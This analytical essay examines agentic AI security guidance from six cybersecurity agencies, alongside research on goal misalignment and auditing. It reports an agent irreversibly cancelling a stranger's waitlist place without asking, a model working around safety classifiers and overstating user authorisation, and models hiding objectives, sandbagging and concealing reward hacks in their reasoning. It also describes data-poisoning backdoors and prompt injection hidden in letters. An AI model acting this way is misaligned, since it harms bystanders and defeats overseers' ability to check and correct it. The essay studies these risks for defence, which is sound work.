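In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States listed a model's own misbehaviour alongside attacks on it, a few months before China's standards committee did the same. They name goal misalignment as a security risk, a subject the British government's 2025 security code does not cover. But only about one in twelve of the practices they recommend concerns an agent's goals. Most of the others limit what the agent can do or record what it did.

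Six cybersecurity agencies published the guidance on 1 May 2026, according to the New Zealand agency's announcement, NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). The guidance is for organisations that build, sell or run AI agents, especially in government and critical infrastructure. It advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering alternatives, such as dropping a low-value process instead of automating it.

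### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups and illustrate each with a short scenario.

| Risk group | What can go wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is weak, for example because the system checks permissions only at start-up | An attacker takes over a scheduling component and reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds |
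| Behaviour | An agent acts unexpectedly, causes harm or becomes exploitable | A malicious insider asks a software-update agent to delete security logs |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | A small coordination flaw overloads the system, and an agent then picks a malicious or badly configured tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents process a payment or record wrongly, and nobody can tell which one made the error |

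An attacker or a malicious insider causes the problem in the first three scenarios, and an ordinary fault causes it in the other two. None of the five shows an agent pursuing a badly chosen goal, even though the agencies discuss misalignment in the behaviour group.

In the behaviour scenario, an organisation gives an agent wide access to company devices so that it can install updates. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs even when the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group. This is a failure of access control, since the agent did what it was asked and the organisation could have prevented the damage by not letting it delete logs.

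The text after the scenario deals more closely with wrong goals. The agencies warn that agents may game their specifications, misread ambiguous instructions, pursue a goal to extremes, behave differently during tests, or misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. All of this can happen in a system that nobody has compromised, just as nobody had compromised ChatGPT when an update made it flatter users.

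### The agent that maximises uptime

The guidance's example of specification gaming is an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime, the share of time the system is running. The agent might disable security updates because installing them means restarting the system.

A hypothetical example shows why this would look like success. Suppose updates take a server down for 10 minutes in a 30-day month, giving it an uptime of 99.977%. An agent that disables the updates raises that to 100%. Suppose also that an unpatched server has a 1% chance each month of a break-in that takes it down for three days, or 4,320 minutes. The expected downtime from break-ins is about 43 minutes a month, more than four times what the agent saved. Yet in 99 months out of 100, uptime would be 100%, and a manager who looked only at that figure would see no reason to intervene.

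Anyone could write such an objective by accident. When the agencies explain what an agent is, their example of a measurable goal is "minimise downtime for this server". They present it as an ordinary instruction and don't give their caution about updates until five pages later.

An organisation could block this shortcut by denying the agent permission to change update settings, provided the agent's job doesn't require that permission. But an agent that also manages updates needs some control over when they happen, so it could postpone them indefinitely. A better objective would count a server as available only if it is running and fully patched.

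### Whether AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems"

The agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. They argue that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" because they depend on the same kinds of software, hardware and networks as other computer systems, and so face many of the same threats. As AI spreads through an organisation, the distinction between AI and non-AI security risks "increasingly disappears".

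This is good practical advice, because security teams already know how to restrict accounts, divide networks and respond to incidents. An organisation that set up a separate AI programme might neglect these basics, which still matter because an attacker can use an agent's stolen password whether or not the agent contains a language model.

The argument covers less of the behaviour group. The hospital algorithm that predicted medical spending was also an IT system, and a security team could have run it flawlessly while it passed over sicker patients. Security frameworks mostly accept whatever purpose a system's owner gives it. The agencies concede part of the point when they write that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for autonomous agents, and that agents may bypass instructions to achieve their objectives. Ordinary software, such as a payroll system, does not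 have the second problem.

A security team that follows the advice would therefore also need a way to deal with goal misalignment. The agencies' recommendations may or may not include one.

### Counting the recommended practices

The guidance has 108 bullet points that recommend practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. The count below leaves out 14 recommendations about future research and cooperation, and 18 general security prerequisites in an appendix.

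The practices in the guidance fall into three groups. A practice concerns the *objective* if following it means stating, testing or examining what the agent is trying to do. Any other practice counts as *general training and testing* if it trains the agent or explores its behaviour and abilities. The remaining practices come under *limiting damage*, which covers restricted access, isolation, human approval, monitoring, logs and similar protections. A few of these, such as teaching staff about AI, fit the group only loosely.

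| Stage | Objective | General training and testing | Limiting damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 | 0 | 13 | 14 |
| Development | 4 | 11 | 19 | 34 |
| Deployment | 2 | 0 | 21 | 23 |
| Operation | 2 | 0 | 35 | 37 |
| All stages | 9 | 11 | 88 | 108 |

The nine practices about objectives make up 8% of the total, and the 88 that limit damage make up 81%. Another coder might classify several items differently. For example, monitoring an agent's output for bias is counted as limiting damage, although it could also reveal a wrong goal, as comparing Black and white patients did at the hospital. But even if all 11 general tests and training methods were counted as practices about objectives, that group's share would rise only to 19%.

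Counting items is unfair to the agencies in one respect, because it gives every item equal weight. A good test for specification gaming could be worth more than ten bullet points about passwords and keys. The standards that the nine practices measure an agent against are more informative than the number of practices.

| Practice | Point of comparison |
|---|---|
| Give the agent a clear order of priority among its instructions | The priorities its designers intended |
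| Test for specification gaming | Performance goals together with security constraints |
| Check that the system has interpreted intent correctly before it acts | The intent behind the request |
| Use red-teaming to find loopholes and unintended behaviour | What the organisation intended |
| Use interpretability tools to see the reasoning behind decisions | None given |
| Set clear, constrained objectives with "do-not-do" rules | Limits the organisation has written |
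| Have a second agent check new tasks | The organisation's policy |
| Flag differences between stated intentions and behaviour | The intentions the agent has stated |
| Monitor for "goal drift" | The approved objective |

Almost every comparison is with something the organisation has already decided. The check for goal drift is an integrity check applied to a goal, because it tests whether the agent's current objective is still the approved one. If the invented hospital gave a booking agent the approved goal "shortest average wait", the agent could book the quick cases first for years without drifting. None of the nine practices involves asking patients, or anyone else an agent affects, whether the objective is good.

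Testing for specification gaming is the most valuable of these measures. A tester who checked the uptime agent's security updates as well as its uptime would find the fault at once. The "do-not-do" rules are more limited because they cover only shortcuts somebody has thought of.

The guidance gets the label *lists together*. The agencies name the risk of a wrong goal and avoid substitution, which would mean answering that risk with integrity measures alone. They also do not claim that a secure agent is an aligned one. In their conclusion, they tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. But they do not ask for separate evidence that an agent's objective is sound. A supplier could implement all 88 protective practices and report that it had followed most of the guidance without testing the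 agent's goal.

### A gym class in Australia

Three months after the guidance appeared, an incident in Australia gave the country's cybersecurity agency a real example of the problem. Australia's ABC News reported it on 10 August 2026. The most detailed retelling is The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*.

A man the ABC called Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, wanted to automate his gym bookings. He used OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, with Anthropic's Claude as the underlying model. When he asked the agent to book him into a popular class, it found that it could reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

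Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had already cancelled the first person's place while testing what it could do, so Andrew was now third. He told it to undo the change, but it couldn't. That person could only rejoin at the back of the list, and apparently nobody told them what had happened.

Accounts differ on whether the first cancellation came before or after Andrew asked about the waiting list. The ABC reported that it came before, according to The Next Web, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) places it after. The booking company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond, so the main evidence is Andrew's account and the agent's messages.

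The booking site did not check whether a user had permission to cancel another user's place. It did block users from making a booking or joining a waiting list on behalf of someone else, so the agent could remove the stranger but not put them back. This is an ordinary security flaw that a person with some technical skill could also have exploited.

The agent misinterpreted its task. If the cancellation came after the request, the agent treated a question about what was possible as permission to try it on a real person. If it came before, the agent had even less excuse, because Andrew had only asked for a class. Either way, it took an irreversible action that disadvantaged a stranger, without asking first. The published accounts describe no tampering with the agent, and a signed copy of the same software could have done the same thing.

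Fixing one fault would not fix the other. The stranger would have kept their position if the site had checked every cancellation, but the agent would have been just as willing to look for another way up the list. Making the agent understand that other people's bookings were off limits would still have left the site's flaw there for the next visitor.

Commentators disagreed about how far Andrew was to blame. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had in effect pointed the agent towards a workaround by asking for something no legitimate feature offered. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* doubted that Andrew could have been much more responsible, since companies advertise agents for booking things. It questioned whether users must now ask for a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list". Graham Barlow of TechRadar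 now adds a similar instruction to every agent prompt, telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before taking any irreversible action.

Barlow's rule is better than a list of forbidden acts because it would cover shortcuts he hasn't thought of. But it still relies on the agent to judge what an ordinary user may do, and the gym's site would have let any user who sent the right technical request cancel a stranger's place.

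The law is also unclear on who is liable. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that software cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. The user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the booking system could each be liable, depending on what the user authorised and which risks were reasonably foreseeable.

### The Australian agency's response

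The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a response the day after the ABC's report. It linked the incident to the "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour" risks in the May guidance and called the agent's conduct specification gaming. It noted that ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and exploitable software make such behaviour more likely. This was a sound reading of an incident that the agency could easily have treated as a simple website flaw.

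The guidance advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review and approve what they do. It advised organisations that run online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate their users properly.

Andrew could have read the guidance in May, followed its first piece of advice and still removed a stranger from the list, because booking a gym class is about as low-risk as a task can be. People tend to judge a task's risk by what could go wrong for them, but here someone else bore the loss.

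Human approval would have worked better. When Andrew later asked the agent to report the flaw to the booking company, it drafted an email and waited for his permission to send it. If it had also asked before the cancellation, the stranger would probably have kept their place. The agent sought approval for a harmless email but not for removing a person from a list. This is a good reason to follow the agencies' advice that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

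The response comes closer to the label *substitutes* than the May guidance does. It names a problem with the agent's goal and recommends limits, security fixes and human review, but it gives no advice on how to state or test an objective. The label still does not apply, because a human reviewer can reject a bad plan as well as an unauthorised one.

The Australian Signals Directorate has also issued a national security alert titled *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*. The term "misalignment", which appeared in a subheading of the joint guidance, is now in the alert's title. The alert's one-line description lists mitigation advice and "guidance on secure AI practices".

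More serious incidents than the gym booking had given the agency reason to worry. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had drawn attention to a test in which OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, accessed Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share models and data. OpenAI had given the models a benchmark that measured their maximum ability in cyberattacks. *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported that Australia's prime minister announced in September that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to the country's healthcare systems.

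PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* examines the government's readiness. The prime minister's department conducted it after an OpenAI incident affected Services Australia, the agency that delivers government payments and services. The review covers expectations for safe AI development and duties to report incidents, as well as the government's own cybersecurity. This range is sensible because better government defences would not change what a developer's model attempts during a test.

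### The case for containment

A security engineer could defend the agencies' priorities by arguing that containment limits harm whatever the agent's goal is. If an agent cannot delete logs, the engineer doesn't have to know whether a malicious insider, a misread instruction or a badly chosen target is likely to make it try.

The alternative is to verify the goal, which nobody can yet do reliably. The agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, and that existing evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. Seth and Sankarapu's point about concealed objectives also applies to agents.

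The advantage can be large. Let $p$ be the chance that an agent misbehaves on a given day, and $H$ the largest number of appointments it could damage that day. Then

$$\text{expected damage per day} \le p \times H.$$

Suppose the hospital's booking agent can change any of 10,000 future appointments. If the hospital limits it to 20 changes a day, $H$ falls by a factor of 500, and engineers can confirm in an afternoon that the limit works. To get the same benefit by improving the agent's behaviour, the hospital would have to reduce $p$ by a factor of 500, for instance from one day in 10 to one in 5,000. Showing the lower rate with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 simulated days without a failure, and the result would hold only if the agent behaved the same way outside the simulation.

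Containment is also practical for companies that buy agents. They usually can't retrain the model or inspect its goals, but they can decide which accounts an agent may use. They can therefore act immediately on the agencies' advice to widen an agent's access gradually and withdraw it after failures.

### Harm within an agent's permissions

The calculation works well for a sudden failure, such as an agent that cancels everything one morning, but badly for a wrong goal, which makes an agent misbehave every day. Over 250 working days, the booking agent could make 5,000 changes without exceeding its daily limit of 20. If its objective is "shortest average wait", many of those changes will put a quick case ahead of an urgent one. The hospital can't remove the agent's permission to book appointments without making it useless, because booking appointments is its job.

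Approval helps only if the person approving can see the problem. A clerk who reviews the day's 20 bookings sees 20 patients with real needs and suitable times, but not the patient who should have been among them. Even the doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study mostly missed the problem.

The agencies recommend approval mainly for actions where mistakes could do serious harm, such as system resets or the deletion of critical records. Making a routine booking or cancelling one place on a gym's waiting list would probably not qualify. The agencies also advise organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. That could bring both cases under review if organisations count the impact on strangers and patients as well as on themselves. But reviewing every small action would remove most of the reason for having an agent.

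The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that agents' logs are long and repetitive, which makes it hard to pick out what matters. They suggest using a second agent to monitor the first, but if both measure success by average waiting time, the second will find nothing wrong.

Containment also has to work, and capable agents are good at finding gaps in it. The Next Web notes that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its models had compromised three real organisations. It also notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 122 test runs. In the gym case, the limits that failed belonged to a company that had never agreed to deal with an agent, so the stranger would have lost their place even if Andrew had locked down his own computer perfectly.

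These are reasons to add checks on goals while keeping containment. The agencies recommend a method that would help, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, although they list it among the measures for future risks, outside the 108 practices. It examines how accidents arise from interactions between people, software and equipment, and the agencies want organisations to use it for safety and security together. The analysis begins with a list of losses that the people involved want to avoid. A hospital that listed "a seriously ill patient waits too long" would have reason to question the goal of "shortest average wait" before deciding which appointments the agent could change.

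## Where integrity and goals affect each other

System integrity and goal correctness affect each other, even though an intact system can have a wrong goal. An attacker who corrupts a system can replace a good goal with a bad one, so an organisation that has chosen a good goal needs integrity to keep it. Records and access to a model can help an auditor find a wrong goal, though training can make those records less informative. Protection can also make a wrong goal harder to correct, if nobody can change the model, and harder to find, if nobody may read the data.

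### What 250 poisoned documents did

Language models learn from huge amounts of public text, so anyone who publishes a web page may be contributing to a future model's training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for data science and AI, reported how few malicious documents an attacker would need to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (also called weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text.

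A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random fragments of words. A model that had learned the backdoor wrote normally until it met the trigger, then produced gibberish. The researchers measured this with *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model gives to the $i$-th of $n$ fragments, based on the text before it, then

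$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right).$$

Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means that each fragment of text is, on average, as hard to guess as one picked at random from 50 options. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, where the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training.

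To attack either the smallest model or the largest, 250 documents were enough, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have meant about 5,400 documents for the largest model.

This backdoor makes the model malfunction but doesn't give it a new goal. The model writes gibberish when its input contains the trigger and otherwise behaves as before. At the invented hospital, a referral letter containing the trigger would produce a nonsensical result, which the staff would probably notice.

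A second experiment came closer. The researchers retrained an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. The attack reverses a safeguard in conversations the attacker chooses, but the model still refuses everywhere else. Anthropic cautions that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing code with hidden flaws.

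### Three ways to replace a good goal

Poisoning without a trigger can change the model's goal in all conditions. Suppose the hospital's supplier trains its model on past letters that doctors have marked for urgency, and an intruder raises the marks on every letter from one clinic. The model learns to always favour that clinic. If the hospital then approves the model and signs the file, the signature will still match every morning, because the intruder changed the training data before the file was signed. The supplier therefore has to protect its training data as well as the finished model.

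Stealing a model's weights, by contrast, leaves the owner's system unchanged but gives the thief a copy to retrain. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, show that such retraining can install a concealed goal. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, and gave versions of it hidden behaviours such as a secret loyalty to a particular country. They trained some versions on 6,000 example conversations, half of them ordinary, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit to it. A thief who did the same to a stolen model could pass the copy off as the original, and its users would have a system with somebody else's goal. Attestation could expose the swap if the users knew what to compare the copy with.

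A prompt injection redirects an AI system without changing its weights. A referral letter could contain hidden text telling a hospital's booking agent to put the referred patient first. If the agent obeys, it works for the letter's author until the task ends, even though every approved file still matches its hash. This is an integrity failure because integrity covers data as well as software, and the author has slipped an unauthorised instruction into the data the agent acts on, though one could argue otherwise since the approved software is still running. File signing won't stop this, so the hospital would have to treat letters as information rather than commands, and limit what the agent can do when that fails.

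All three routes make security more valuable for systems that run for a long time. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that the hospital's approved goal is right, and a 2% chance each month that an attack replaces the goal without anyone noticing. After two years, the chance that the running system has a right goal is

$$0.7 \times 0.98^{24} \approx 0.43.$$

If better security cuts the monthly risk to 0.1%, the result is about 0.68. A hospital that neglects security could therefore lose much of the benefit of choosing its goal well.

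A model's own behaviour can also weaken integrity measures. Anthropic reports that internal monitoring caught rare cases of its Mythos 5.1 model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This can happen without an outside attacker, and if such a model can edit its own logs, the evidence may disappear too.

### A search for a hidden objective

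According to *AI Deception* (2025), auditors can look for a wrong goal in three ways. They can search the training data for material that might have taught it, question the model, or examine its weights and internal activity. The last two need no records of how the developer built the model, but the first is possible only if the developer kept the data and is willing to share it.

In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment that tested whether such audits work. Its researchers trained a model to seek high ratings from the scoring models used in training, including by exploiting errors those scoring models supposedly made. This led it to recommend bottled water too often, for example. The researchers also trained it to keep this objective secret. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, while the fourth could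 only send it messages and read the replies.

Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of the four teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that the team that failed was the one without access to the training data. This fits the idea that access helps, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was this one.

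Still, the experiment is good evidence that auditability can contribute to goal correctness. The teams had to work out why the model behaved oddly, and they could use documents from its training to find the cause. The records would also need integrity, since a developer could have misled the teams by removing the revealing documents before handing over the data.

After finding a system's objective, an auditor may still have to judge whether it is a good one. Anthropic's researchers had chosen an objective that everybody would recognise as bad, but the hospital's auditor would have to decide whether "shortest average wait" was a good aim.

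### What automated auditors found

Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use tools for examining its internal activity. The agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts, partly because it tended to get stuck on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The training data search and the internal-activity tools were both important to success.

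*AuditBench* is a much broader test, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues generously counted an investigation as successful if any of the ten was right. The table gives some of the results.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
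| Conversation, plus a helper model that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that prompted the model in many ways to write a user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus an adjustment to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that did need it helped mainly with the easier models, where five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. This may not conflict with the March 2025 result, because the losing team then could not search the training data, and none of the *AuditBench* tools searched it either.

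Averages also hide some large differences. One hidden behaviour was a tendency to argue subtly against AI regulation. In one group of models, an agent limited to conversation never found it, while an agent with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words found it 88% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues found that in other cases agents used helpful tools too rarely, followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour without recognising it as the answer. A regulator that obtained full access for an auditor might therefore learn little if the auditor didn't know how to use it.

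How hard a model works to conceal its goal also affects whether auditors can detect it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the British institute's auditors faced models that deliberately hid their abilities, along with harmless models designed to look suspicious. The auditors could not reliably tell the two groups apart, even when they could examine the models' internal activity and retrain them.

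Companies already use these methods before release. For example, Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 includes an automated behavioural audit. The model did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5. A good score on such an audit is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the auditor may have missed a fault.

### How a complete record became less informative

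Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is often an auditor's most useful record. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that a second model reading this reasoning could catch *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The second model did this far better than a monitor that saw only the first model's actions and outputs. It could even be weaker than the model it monitored.

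It seems natural to use such a monitor in training and penalise every shortcut it sees. Suppose a model earns a reward

$$R = T - \lambda M,$$

where $T$ is its score on the task, $M$ is 1 if its reasoning mentions a shortcut and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the penalty. With invented numbers, let honest work score 0.4 on average, let a shortcut score 1, and let $\lambda$ be 0.7. Honest work then earns 0.4, an admitted shortcut earns 0.3, and a shortcut the model doesn't mention earns 1. The penalty makes honesty about shortcuts the worst option, and training favours silence.

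Google described a similar case in October 2026. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

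These percentages have different bases, so a hypothetical count helps to compare them. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period at the start of training, and that actual shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The model would be taking more shortcuts than before, including about four times as many that it didn't mention. An auditor would still think it was improving, because counting admitted shortcuts would show a fall of about 10%, and searching for suspicious words would show a fall of 61%.

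A tamper-evident log wouldn't help here. Training had made the reasoning the model wrote down less revealing, and the log would only confirm that nobody had altered it afterward.

The evidence comes from one small run, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a large model. Google compared it with a similar run in which grading no longer covered the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

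Other developers may face the same problem. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's newsletter commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, has a heading about the company exposing its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also warns that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and that models can learn to hide information in it if developers monitor and penalise it.

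An auditor can protect against this by asking how the developer treated the reasoning in training, and by checking the model's behaviour without relying on the model's account of it. Google noticed the rise in shortcuts because it also examined the solutions.

### Locked models and authorised change

An auditor's discovery is useful only if somebody can then change the system, and tamper-resistance can make that harder. Suppose the hospital finds that the goal of "shortest average wait" is harming its sickest patients, but the booking system accepts only files signed by its supplier, which has gone out of business. The protection against tampering now also prevents the hospital from correcting the goal.

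Even a routine safeguard can delay a fix. Some secure devices refuse to install older software, including genuine signed versions, so that attackers can't bring back a version with a known weakness. In April 2025, OpenAI fixed a problem by returning to an older model. A company with a strict rule against older versions would first have had to approve and sign the previous model again as a new release. That could take minutes if the company had prepared, and much longer if not.

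The conflict is greater for models designed to withstand retraining, because retraining is also one of the main ways to repair a model. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor gradually became less effective, though how quickly depended on how they had planted it. Taylor and colleagues also found that brief retraining on correct examples could restore abilities their models had been hiding. A model that resisted all retraining would keep any backdoor or concealed behaviour along with its safeguards.

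Developers would therefore want a model to resist only unauthorised retraining, which is difficult because the weights contain no information about who is retraining them. A developer could partly solve this by saving a copy of the model before adding the resistance and guarding that copy closely. It could then repair the copy and add the resistance again, but it would have another valuable file to protect.

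For signed systems there is a better solution. An organisation can divide the power to approve changes among several people. Suppose each signing key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year and a 10% chance of being unavailable in an emergency, independently of the others. With a single key, those are also the chances that a thief can make a change and that the hospital can't. If three people hold keys and any two can approve a change, a thief needs at least two keys:

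$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%.$$

The hospital is locked out only if at least two keyholders are unavailable:

$$3 \times 0.10^2 \times 0.90 + 0.10^3 = 2.8\%.$$

Both risks fall, so security can improve without slowing correction. The gain would be smaller if the keyholders shared an office or a password manager, because one burglary or outage could then affect them all.

Shared keys also don't guarantee that the keyholders will recognize when a goal needs changing. All three keyholders at the hospital might be managers who like the waiting-time figures. Patients and doctors need a way to ask for a review, and someone other than those managers should be able to pause the system during the review. Each extra person who can pause it gives an attacker another target, but an attacker could do much less harm by pausing bookings and returning the hospital to manual scheduling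 than by rewriting the ranking.

### Privacy and the data an auditor needs

Deleting data is one of the simplest ways to protect privacy, but it also removes evidence. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi notes that customers who want to use Anthropic's Fable 5 must let the company keep their data for 30 days. A customer with strict confidentiality rules might have to choose another model. Yet 30 days would be too short for some audits. If a patient at the hospital waits nine weeks for an appointment, a 30-day limit would erase the record of the original booking decision more than a month before she is seen, perhaps before anyone noticed the delay.

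The hospital could ease this conflict by setting different limits for different records. It could delete the full text of a referral letter early, because that text is highly sensitive. A short record of the urgency mark, the model version, the booking date and the eventual appointment reveals less, so the hospital could keep it for years under a code instead of a name. Someone who knows when a neighbour visited the hospital might still recognise the entry.

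Audits for bias need more sensitive information, such as the records of race that Obermeyer and colleagues used. A hospital that doesn't want its software team to see patients' race could leave those records with a separate trusted body. The hospital would send that body coded scores and health measures, and the body would match them with race and return only the group totals. Holding this data would make the body an attractive target for attackers, so it should delete the matched file once it has finished.

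Outside auditors can also work without taking data away. In a secure research environment, they analyze the data on the hospital's computers, and staff check the results before releasing them. This protects patients from careless copying of their data, but it lets the hospital control which results are released. An independent reviewer should settle any dispute about whether a result is too sensitive to release or merely embarrassing to the hospital.

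*Differential privacy* gives a mathematical guarantee for published results. It adds random noise so that no single person's record can make much difference. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of records that differ by one patient, and let $A$ be the method that produces the published figure. For every set of possible results $S$, the method must satisfy

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S].$$

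A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding or removing one patient can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. A standard way to achieve this for a simple count is to add random noise that shifts the count up or down by 10 on average.

Suppose 400 urgent patients need an interpreter and 120 of them waited more than six weeks, compared with 160 of the 1,600 other urgent patients. The true rates are 30% and 10%. If noise changed each count by up to 10, the first rate would appear to be between 27.5% and 32.5%, and the second between 9.4% and 10.6%. The auditor would still clearly see the gap. But if only 12 patients had a rare disability and four of them waited too long, the same noise would hide the pattern. People in small groups are the easiest to identify, so they most need the protection that noise provides, but the noise may also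 conceal harm to them. A longer study period would help by making the group larger.

Each further question an auditor asks also weakens the privacy guarantee, so auditors who work this way have to choose their questions in advance, which is hard when nobody yet knows what is wrong with a system. An auditor could reasonably start with a small number of complete cases from patients who agree to share them. A doctor who read 50 such files might notice that patients with complicated illnesses kept being moved down the queue, and the auditor could then use the protected data to find out how many other patients this had happened to.
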